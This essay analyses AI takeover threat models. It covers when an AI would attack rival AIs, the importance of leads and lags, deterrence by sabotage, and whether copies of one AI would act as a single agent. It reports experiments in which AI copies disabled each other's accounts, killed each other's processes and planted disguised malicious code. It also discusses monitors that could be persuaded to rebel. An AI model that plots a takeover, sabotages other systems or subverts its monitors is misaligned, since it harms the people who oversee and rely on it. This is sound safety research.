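Suppose an AI values winning at 100, not attacking at 40, and failing at 30. It will attack if its chance of success is above about 14%. If failure would bring severe retaliation and is worth −200, it will attack only if that chance is above 80%. An AI with a 63% chance would attack in the first case but not in the second, so the lead it needs may depend on how bad it considers failure.

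The follower almost always defends itself, because it may lose everything if it doesn't, and an unnecessary defence wastes only some resources. It could also attack first, but it would succeed only if its attack time plus its lag were less than the leader's defence time (AT + LT < DT). With an attack time of 30 days and a lag of 14, the leader's defence would have to take more than 44 days.

An AI may not know whether it is the leader, particularly if companies keep their best systems secret, and this uncertainty makes defence more attractive. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and that a rival would attack if ahead and defend if behind. If a leader's attack on a defender succeeds 63% of the time, as before, attacking would give the AI about a 32% chance of winning and a 50% chance of destruction, because a rival that was ahead would strike first. Defending would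 give it no chance of winning outright but would reduce the chance of destruction to about 32%.

More rivals have a similar effect, because a single winner has to defeat all of them. If an AI had a 63% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating them all would be about 10%. The real chance would probably be higher, since most rivals would be further behind than the nearest one, and an attack that worked on one might well work on others.

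### What the model leaves out

In the model, a successful attack disables a rival for good, and a completed defence stops every later attack. But real attacks often do partial damage, and attackers try again. A defence that was good enough on day 24 might fail on day 200 against an AI that had doubled its capability several times since. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making the chance of success depend on how capable each side is at the time. They accept that the course of the takeoff would then matter after all.

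They also assume that the AIs do not bargain, although war destroys things that both sides could have shared. Suppose two AIs compete for resources worth 100, the leader has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 50 on average to the leader and 30 to the follower, so both should prefer any division that gives the leader between 50 and 70.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend their assumption by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who showed in 1995 that such bargains can fail if the sides hide their strength or cannot trust each other's promises. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, when war will be worth 80 to the leader and nothing to the follower. The leader may promise to keep today's division, but the follower has little reason to believe it and may prefer to fight now.

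In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to a conflict between AIs and people. He expects bargaining to be unusually difficult because AI capabilities keep growing and are hard for people to measure. The two sides might also lack shared limits on fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or stop at a river, but an AI may have no cities or territory.

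The assumption of no bargaining is still too strong. AIs might be able to trust each other's promises if they could read each other's code, and a follower that could still do serious damage would have something to bargain with.

*The polarity problem* leaves people out almost entirely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that people might refuse to build power-seeking AIs or might detect and disable them, but they leave both possibilities out of their model. This omission makes takeoff time look less important than it is. A government that saw a dangerous AI developing could cut off its electricity or bomb its data centre, and it would have far more time to decide if takeoff took two years rather than two weeks.

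### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than any AI company seems to have now. Yet during those years, Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

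The United States still had only about 50 atomic bombs by the middle of 1948, and would have had to deliver them with propeller-driven bombers. In May 1949, a US military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not think this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might also have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

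*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that senior officers joined the calls for a preventive war, but that the idea never got further than a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower objected to the number of people it would kill, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

The Americans did not know how much time they had. A month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. Soviet spies had passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

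In the model's terms, the lag was 49 months, but preparing an attack that would have won control of the world would have taken longer. The Soviet Union needed almost no time to prepare its defense because its army was already in the middle of Europe. A large lead in one technology was not enough when the rival was strong in other ways.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes willingness in the definition, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use gives no decisive advantage. This stricter definition makes it easier to explain why the monopoly failed to bring control, but whether a lead is enough then depends on the holder's restraint, and Bostrom expects an AI to be less restrained than a state.

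### Whether a lead in AI would count for more

People who expect a small lead in AI to be decisive usually argue that an AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could design a better version of itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. He expects that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would make even nuclear weapons useless against the leader.

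An early prediction of this kind has not come true so far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". At the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level on public measures and Google is close behind, though one company could still pull away.

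In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in AI progress would be decisive. On a numbered scale of capability, an AI at level 30 might easily dominate a world where other AIs were at level 15, but not one where they were at level 29. They also think a leader would struggle to get 15 levels ahead. Followers can train on the leader's answers, and companies reach only about the second or third of five security levels in a widely used scheme, the fifth of which would withstand the most determined attacks by states.

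An intelligence explosion might create such a gap anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a state that has lost control of its AI does not have a decisive advantage. This is a good answer to a government that hopes to rule the world, but it doesn't show that the AI itself could not do so.

They use these doubts to question the usual case for racing, which treats two rival states as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

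| The state's choice and its rival's | Usual case for racing | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of racing alone, because a lead may not bring control, and the value of both states racing, because that risks a catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, racing is still better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back. Their case depends on a further claim, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. That is plausible, but the table cannot show it.

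History also gives some reason to expect a lead to be temporary. Lawfare notes that weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to build them, and predicts that AI will spread faster still because digital technology is easier to copy. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, but it is weaker evidence about a leader that could use its lead of a few months or years to stop everyone else from copying its technology.

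### What an attack would need

A takeover that needs new factories would take much longer than one that needs only computers. The Manhattan Project, for example, spent more than 90% of its budget on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. An AI that already knew exactly how to build an atomic bomb would still have needed most of that industry.

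Chips are also slow to produce. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Such a factory needs a steady supply of power, and the data centres that use its chips need far more. An AI might speed up design and planning, but concrete still has to set and people still have to install the machines.

Robots could eventually take over that work. The world had fewer than 5 million industrial robots in 2024, and most of them were arms fixed in one place. To reach a billion, the number would have to double nearly eight times, which would take almost eight years if it doubled every year, or almost eight months if it doubled every month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed more slowly than other AI, which may, for at least some years, prevent a leader from making weapons fast enough to gain a decisive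 advantage.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that new weapons may need slow physical experiments, may be hard to fit into existing armed forces, and may fail when someone first uses them in war. An attacker planning a surprise attack can rarely practise against its enemy beforehand.

Attack time therefore depends on what the attack is meant to achieve.

| Aim | What the AI would need | What might defeat it |
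|---|---|---|
| Disable rival AIs | Computers and a way into the rivals' systems | Backups, spare chips and developers who start again |
| Disarm nuclear powers | The location of nearly every weapon and a way to destroy them at once, or an excellent missile defence | A few surviving weapons |
| Rule without human help | Robots, power stations and chip factories | Years in which people can resist or refuse to work |

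Disarming a nuclear power leaves very little room for error. If a country had 10 missile submarines at sea and an attacker had a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would survive. One submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

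An AI's lead may only need to be long enough for its first, mostly digital attack. If that attack quickly disabled its rivals and kept them from recovering, the lead would no longer shrink, and the AI could take years to achieve the rest of its three aims. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor able to halt its rivals' technology while improving its own will eventually dominate the world. But unless the AI could hide what it had done, the attack would alert the people who still ran its power stations.

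Even a very large technological lead may not be enough to govern people who resist. The United States was vastly better equipped than the Taliban for 20 years and still left Afghanistan in 2021. American leaders cared about losing lives and money and could withdraw, which might not be true of an AI with an army of robots.

### Striking the leader before it wins

A state that expected to lose the race might attack the leader's data centres while it still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with spying and secret sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data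 centres only as a last resort.

The threat is fairly credible at present. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Powerful states could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all this would take time and money the leader would rather spend getting further ahead.

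Such attacks would change the contest that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe. The follower would not have to build its own AI in time, or at all. Russia, for example, could damage an American data centre without having an advanced model of its own. A lead would then be enough only if the leader could also protect its computers from the time its rivals became seriously worried until it won.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force an ambitious state to spend heavily on protection and would push it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a project down, but it largely concedes that the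 threat may not stop one.

It is also hard to say when a rival should strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their successors without people. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. But foreign governments would first have to notice that the line had been crossed. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a spy agency would probably know less.

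Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could buy time but not last. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to build a given AI, and eventually there may be no large data centre to bomb. They also worry that a mistaken report about what a rival was training might lead a state to attack and start a nuclear war.

Researchers at RAND have suggested nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the companies, computers and networks that AI depends on more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, while these proposals are meant to make attacks on them pointless. Resilience should make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would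 also protect a leader that really was trying to take over.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races. A rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of the AI. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and states might take a similar risk if they saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratory. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there.

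Military power is easier to judge when it consists of things each side can roughly count, such as missiles and aircraft. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore both believe they were ahead. In the model, uncertainty about who is ahead favours defence. Between real states it could instead encourage attack, if each became confident of winning or afraid that it was about to lose.

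The danger of losing control also affects how large a lead has to be. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get well ahead partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. Suppose again that an attack takes 30 days, a defence 10 and the lag is 90. The leader could spend up to 70 days checking that its AI was trustworthy before relying on it. With a lag of 14 days it would have no time to spare, and a government that insisted on winning would have to use an AI it had barely tested. A misaligned AI trying to take over for itself would not need these checks, although it might want to check that its successors would share its aims.

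### A private lead in cryptography

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and military orders. They had told the US government, but most of the world could not see what they had found. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the discoveries concerned systems now in use and led US officials to urge a faster switch away from them. The officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries were separate from the results on newer, lattice-based cryptography that Anthropic had published on November 30.

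The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

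Even a short lead might matter in this case. Changing the cryptography in every bank, phone and satellite takes years. The US government had planned to take until 2035 to move its own systems to methods that resist quantum computers. If someone could exploit a serious weakness within days, defence would take far longer than attack, and under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule the discoverer would win however small its lead.

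Neither company has come closer to ruling the world, however. Breaking a code lets an attacker read or forge messages, which could do enormous damage, but it does not by itself make anyone obey. The companies also reported their findings to a government with power over them. An AI acting for itself, or a company that wanted to rule, might have kept such findings secret.

Both companies had found weaknesses at around the same time, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a private lead of this kind may be short, but it could still outlast the few days a prepared attacker would need.

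### What the leading AI could do in 2026

The size of a lead hardly matters if the leading AI is too weak to carry out an attack. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims.

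Taking control of the world is much harder than causing a catastrophe, so if METR is right, the best AI that Anthropic had in July could not have taken over even with no rivals. But this protection weakens as models become more capable. METR also considered only what the models might do against people's wishes, not what their owners might do with them.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An AI that became strong enough to attack might therefore do so before its developer knew it could.

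## Whether copies of one AI would act as one agent

An AI strong enough to attack its rivals would probably run as thousands or millions of copies. Arguments about one AI's lead over its rivals rest on the assumption that these copies would act as one side, but they might not. Marbled crayfish all belong to a single clone, yet they control nothing as a group because each animal acts for itself. If each copy of the leading AI also acted for itself, the copies together would be more like a species with a head start than a single ruler.

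### What copies share

Copies of a model run on the same weights. Given the same text, they compute practically the same probabilities for what comes next, but the software usually picks among the likely continuations at random, so their answers can differ. Copies may also have different instructions, users, tools and records of what they have done. If a developer trains one of them further, its weights change and it is no longer strictly a copy. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that exact copies are rare in practice, because even the instructions and the surrounding software would have to match.

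Copies of an AI would have to meet three conditions to act as one agent. They would need the same dispositions, so that they behave alike in the same situation. They would need the same goals about the world, so that they want the same outcomes whichever copy brings them about. They would also need to be able to coordinate by finding out what the others are doing, dividing up the work and settling disagreements. Identical weights largely give copies the same dispositions but do not guarantee shared goals or coordination.

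Suppose Ana and Ben want to buy the same house, and each has a copy of the same AI to bid for them. Each copy has the goal "my user wins". The copies have identical dispositions, so if they swapped places, each would do what the other had been doing. But "my user" means Ana to one copy and Ben to the other, so they are opponents. If both had the goal "Ana wins", Ben's copy would stop bidding.

Philosophers call a goal agent-relative if it refers to whoever has it, as "help my user" and "keep myself running" do. A million copies of an AI that each wanted to keep itself running might fight over the same chips. Copies that only wanted the world to contain more paperclips would not have this problem, since it would not matter which of them made the paperclips. AI companies train assistants to serve whichever user they have, but also to respect some limits that don't depend on the user. It is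 hard to say which kind of goal would matter more in an AI that sought power.

Copies that have the same goal can still fail to coordinate. If a hundred copies notice the same fault in a power grid and all go to repair it, 99 of them waste their time while other faults get worse.

### Why copies might hold together

An AI can start a copy with the same weights and memory, so the two begin identical, unlike a parent and a child, who gets a random half of each parent's genes and then has different experiences. If the copies' goals are not agent-relative, meaning that no copy gives special weight to itself, one might accept deletion when another could make better use of its chips.

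Copies could also communicate much faster than people, who speak two or three words a second and often misunderstand each other. In principle, copies could send each other the numbers their networks compute, without putting them into words. Because the copies have the same weights, those numbers should mean much the same thing to each of them.

Even copies with conflicting goals might cooperate, because each can predict what the other will do. The usual illustration is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies choose at the same time and cannot make a binding agreement. Kundu and colleagues use these payoffs:

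| | Copy B cooperates | Copy B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Copy A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each copy gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard conclusion is that both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would each get by cooperating.

But if the copies are certain to choose alike, a copy can expect 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this reasoning superrationality. Evidential decision theory supports it because a copy's choice is good evidence of what its twin will choose, while causal decision theory rejects it because the choice doesn't cause the twin's.

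Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right, but predicting what copies will do depends more on which theory AIs follow. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the twin might not match it. Let p be the chance that the twin follows the same reasoning and so makes the same choice. If the twin otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is worth 2p on average and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 75%. If the twin otherwise defects, cooperating is still worth 2p but defecting is always worth 1, so cooperating is better when p is above 50%.

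Cooperation is harder to guarantee in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far players can fall short of the best outcome they could reach by all acting alike. If each of n players is similar to every other to degree b, the shortfall is at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs. With b at 0.95, that is 5% for two players, 37% for ten and more than 99% for a hundred. This limit is a worst case, and they also show that in some group games any b above one half is enough for full cooperation.

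The argument also works best when the copies face the same choice. If one copy controls a data centre and another needs chips from it, the second's decision is much weaker evidence of what the first will do. Even where the argument works, it only gives the copies a reason to keep a truce. Ana's and Ben's copies might agree not to sabotage each other, but they would still want different people to get the house.

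### Cooperation games between models

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They asked nine models to play the game above for as many points as possible, and told each how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, began to cooperate as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

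Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and seldom about the total for both players. This is partly because the instructions told them to maximise their own points, but it still means the cooperation came from a shared way of reasoning and is not evidence of a shared goal. The cooperation was also easy to trigger on false grounds, since Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses.

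Models do not seem to favor copies of themselves either. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, covers over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When the other agent's choices matched its own, a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), older models played a 20-round game in which each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% before the players shared it equally. In one experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to put collective welfare first contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when they knew they were playing against themselves. Knowing this made no significant difference for copies told to put their own payoff first.

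In an earlier experiment with two players, Long and Teplica falsely told models that they were playing against themselves. Most of the models gave less if their instructions favoured the common good and more if their instructions were selfish. So the models showed no general tendency to treat a copy as an ally.

Games about matching choices show more clearly what copies share. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some won if they matched another player, and some won if they differed. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

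| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were much better than people at choosing the same thing and much worse at choosing different things when that was the goal. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy changed the rates by only about two percentage points. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies picked the same answer only 12% of the time. The copies could have done better, but they either did not find this method or did not use it well. A takeover would need copies to do many different things at once, so difficulty choosing differently is a serious weakness.

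*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports a similar trade-off across 276 pairs of models and eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced work that was less novel and creative.

### Copies working in teams

The closest real test of the Ana and Ben example comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed.

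Copies of every model tested ended up in a "turf war." Each copy assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work. Each copy was pursuing the goal in its instructions, and having the same weights did not prevent the conflict.

Newer models were better at ending the conflict. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. But Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability also made them quicker to use force.

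Copies also do not automatically share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four copies of a model a choice, such as whom to hire, and split the facts among them so that the ones all four knew pointed to the wrong answer. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time. Copies in the groups failed to mention facts that only they knew, or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

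Large teams of copies have done impressive work when people organised them well. In Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The 100,000-line compiler took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. While there were many separate faults to fix, each copy could work on a different one. But when they tried to compile Linux, a very large program, all 16 hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files, so each copy could look for faults in a different part of Linux.

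In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. They took 11 days and proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way, according to Anthropic. The agents had one goal and could check by computer whether each step was right. They also had help from a platform that arranged the statements in a tree and tracked which depended on which, as described by DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University.

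These successes show that copies can pursue a shared goal on a very large scale, but people chose the goal and built much of the system that divided the work. An AI acting for itself would have to do both, and it may soon be able to. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 copies shared a forum and chose for themselves where to look for security flaws in software. They specialised and made their own tools, and the copies of Mythos Preview found 266 flaws.

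### Drift, shared errors and policing

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days. Copies that ran for years would have very different memories, and memory can change behaviour greatly even when the weights stay the same. In one of the four games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated every time with no record of earlier rounds, 0.2% of the time with a record of one round, 99.3% with three, and never with five. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, it almost always cooperated whatever it remembered.

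A model's behavior also depends on its persona and the stakes. In *More at Stake* (2026), all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one when the payoffs were very small. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona. Two copies with slightly different jobs might therefore behave less alike than one would expect from their identical weights.

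Further training could separate the copies more permanently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models differ between generations as well as between companies. An AI that replaced its copies with an improved successor would have to make sure the successor shared its aims, and any older copies still running might not accept the change.

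An AI could keep its copies from drifting apart by restarting each one every morning from the same weights and an empty memory, but the copies would forget what they had learned the day before. If they left notes, the notes could pass on a change of aims along with useful knowledge. Dividing the work also lets copies diverge, because a copy that spends years running a port will know things that the others don't and may come to care about the port for its own sake.

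Copies that stay alike make the same mistakes, so they can act in unison without any of them benefiting. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 copies started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their part of the project the same name. In another, copies that shared a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted only 117. Copies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

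A large population also makes rare failures common. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per day of turning against the rest, about one would do so every day on average. With one monitor for every 100 copies, one more for every 100 monitors, and so on, about 10,100 monitors could watch all the copies, adding only about 1% to the population. A greater problem is that the monitors would probably be copies too, so an argument that persuaded one copy to rebel might also persuade its monitor.

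### The comparison with cancer

Some critics of superintelligence compare it to a tumour. They imagine a mat of bacteria in which some cells propose building a "super-cell" that could grow and divide without the usual limits and outcompete every normal cell. Each group of cells fears that another group will build one first. But super-cells did not take over the Earth. Normal cells joined together into bodies that keep such growths in check, and trillions of them working together eventually flew to the Moon. The critics conclude that people should get better at cooperating instead of building a superintelligence.

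The comparison holds in several ways. A tumour grows from the body's own cells and takes resources meant for the whole body, and an AI that came out of human society could likewise take resources meant for that society. The most capable organisms did not evolve by making one cell larger and larger. Competition can also push each group towards something that leaves them all worse off.

The cancer analogy fails on the most important point, because a tumour does not act as one agent. Even the cancer that has spread around the world in dogs controls nothing. A million copies of an AI that shared a goal and divided up the work would be much more like the body than the tumour, so the analogy gives no reason to expect them to lose.

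Bodies also acquired their defences through natural selection among many bodies. Humanity has only one civilisation, so it cannot acquire defences against a hostile superintelligence in this way. A tumour usually dies with its host because it cannot do the work of the other organs, but an AI with enough robots might not need humans.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about conflict inside an AI. A copy that began to work for itself would resemble a cancer cell, particularly if it could take chips from the others to run more copies of itself. Bodies limit this danger partly by starting from a single fertilised egg. An AI could create a similar bottleneck at any time by restarting all its copies from one stored set of weights. A rebel copy could survive this only by changing the stored weights or by running on computers that the others did not control.

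### When many copies are one AI

For the purpose of controlling the world, a million copies would be one AI if they had the same goal regardless of which copy achieved it, had a way to settle disagreements that every copy accepted, and kept both traits as they learned. A good test is whether a copy would give up its own task, its chips or even its existence when the common goal required it, without the others forcing it. Current systems come fairly close to this during a project like the Fermat proof. But the same systems can start sabotaging each other when their instructions conflict, so the running copies of Claude, which serve millions of different users, are not all one agent.

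Copies of an AI would not need perfect unity to take power. Countries have won wars while their ministries quarrelled, and the AI would need only enough united copies to defeat those who resisted, including any copies that took the other side. A small group of copies might also give orders to the rest. That would be closer to a government than to a single mind, and the other copies could in principle refuse to obey, though training might make refusal very rare.

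Copies with different goals could instead form an alliance, because each would expect the others to reason as it does. If their agreement were self-enforcing, the alliance would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it began as a deal among a million agents.

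## Whether either outcome would last, and which is safer for people

Many AIs could become a single ruler by making a self-enforcing deal, and a single ruler could split if its copies came into conflict. So whichever arrangement comes first may not shape most of the future.

### Whether many AIs would stay divided

Bostrom expects an eventual singleton partly because political units have grown. People lived first in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, it ends with a single authority. He thinks a catastrophe could speed it up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

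Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The trend has not been steady either. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Global institutions can seldom force a state to do anything. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb but cannot use force.

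Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even if several AIs share power after the first transition to machine intelligence, a second technological transition could be large enough to give one of them a decisive advantage. To stay divided, the world would have to get through every such transition without a single ruler emerging. If each of ten transitions had a 20% chance of producing one, the chance of staying divided through all ten would be about 11%.

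The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure seems too high, because Britain's output rose by a factor of about 17 relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%. This would still be an enormous lead, but several nuclear powers might produce the other 25%.

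The AIs could also unite by agreement. Rivals spend resources guarding against each other, so all of them might gain from a merger that made this unnecessary. Trust is again the difficulty, because the stronger side may be able to use the resources it gains from a deal to demand the rest later.

Besides reading each other's code, AIs might change themselves so that they could not break a promise. Assadi also discusses Bostrom and Carl Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. A treaty bot strong enough to overrule its makers on everything important would be a singleton.

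But each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the machine. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Assadi also doubts that AIs could read each other's code, because a neural network may be as hard for other AIs to understand as a brain is for people. More capable AIs would presumably be better at both finding and hiding tricks.

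Bostrom thinks wider use of cryptography may make strongly centralised singletons harder to form, especially as more of life and the economy moves online. A ruler can't easily stop a plot if it can't read the plotters' messages. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 make this protection look less dependable, although developers can replace broken methods. Encryption also can't hide a data centre's power supply. Cryptography can even help rivals unite, because they could use it to lock up money that anyone who broke their agreement would lose.

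Nuclear weapons protect weak states more directly. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery that could hit Seoul. This protection could end if one country learned to block nuclear missiles.

Distance has protected people as well. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land but could not reach some remote islands until ships improved. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands as an example. Space might offer similar protection because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, but a rival AI could now reach any island on Earth.

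### Whether a single ruler would last

A ruler of the whole world has no foreign enemies, so the main threats would come from inside. Bostrom thinks a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Assadi adds that an AI need not have a succession crisis, and that if its goals drifted, restoring an earlier version might be possible.

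Permanence is still a very strong claim. If a ruler had a 0.1% chance of losing control each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. Assadi points out that even a million years would be a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life.

Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

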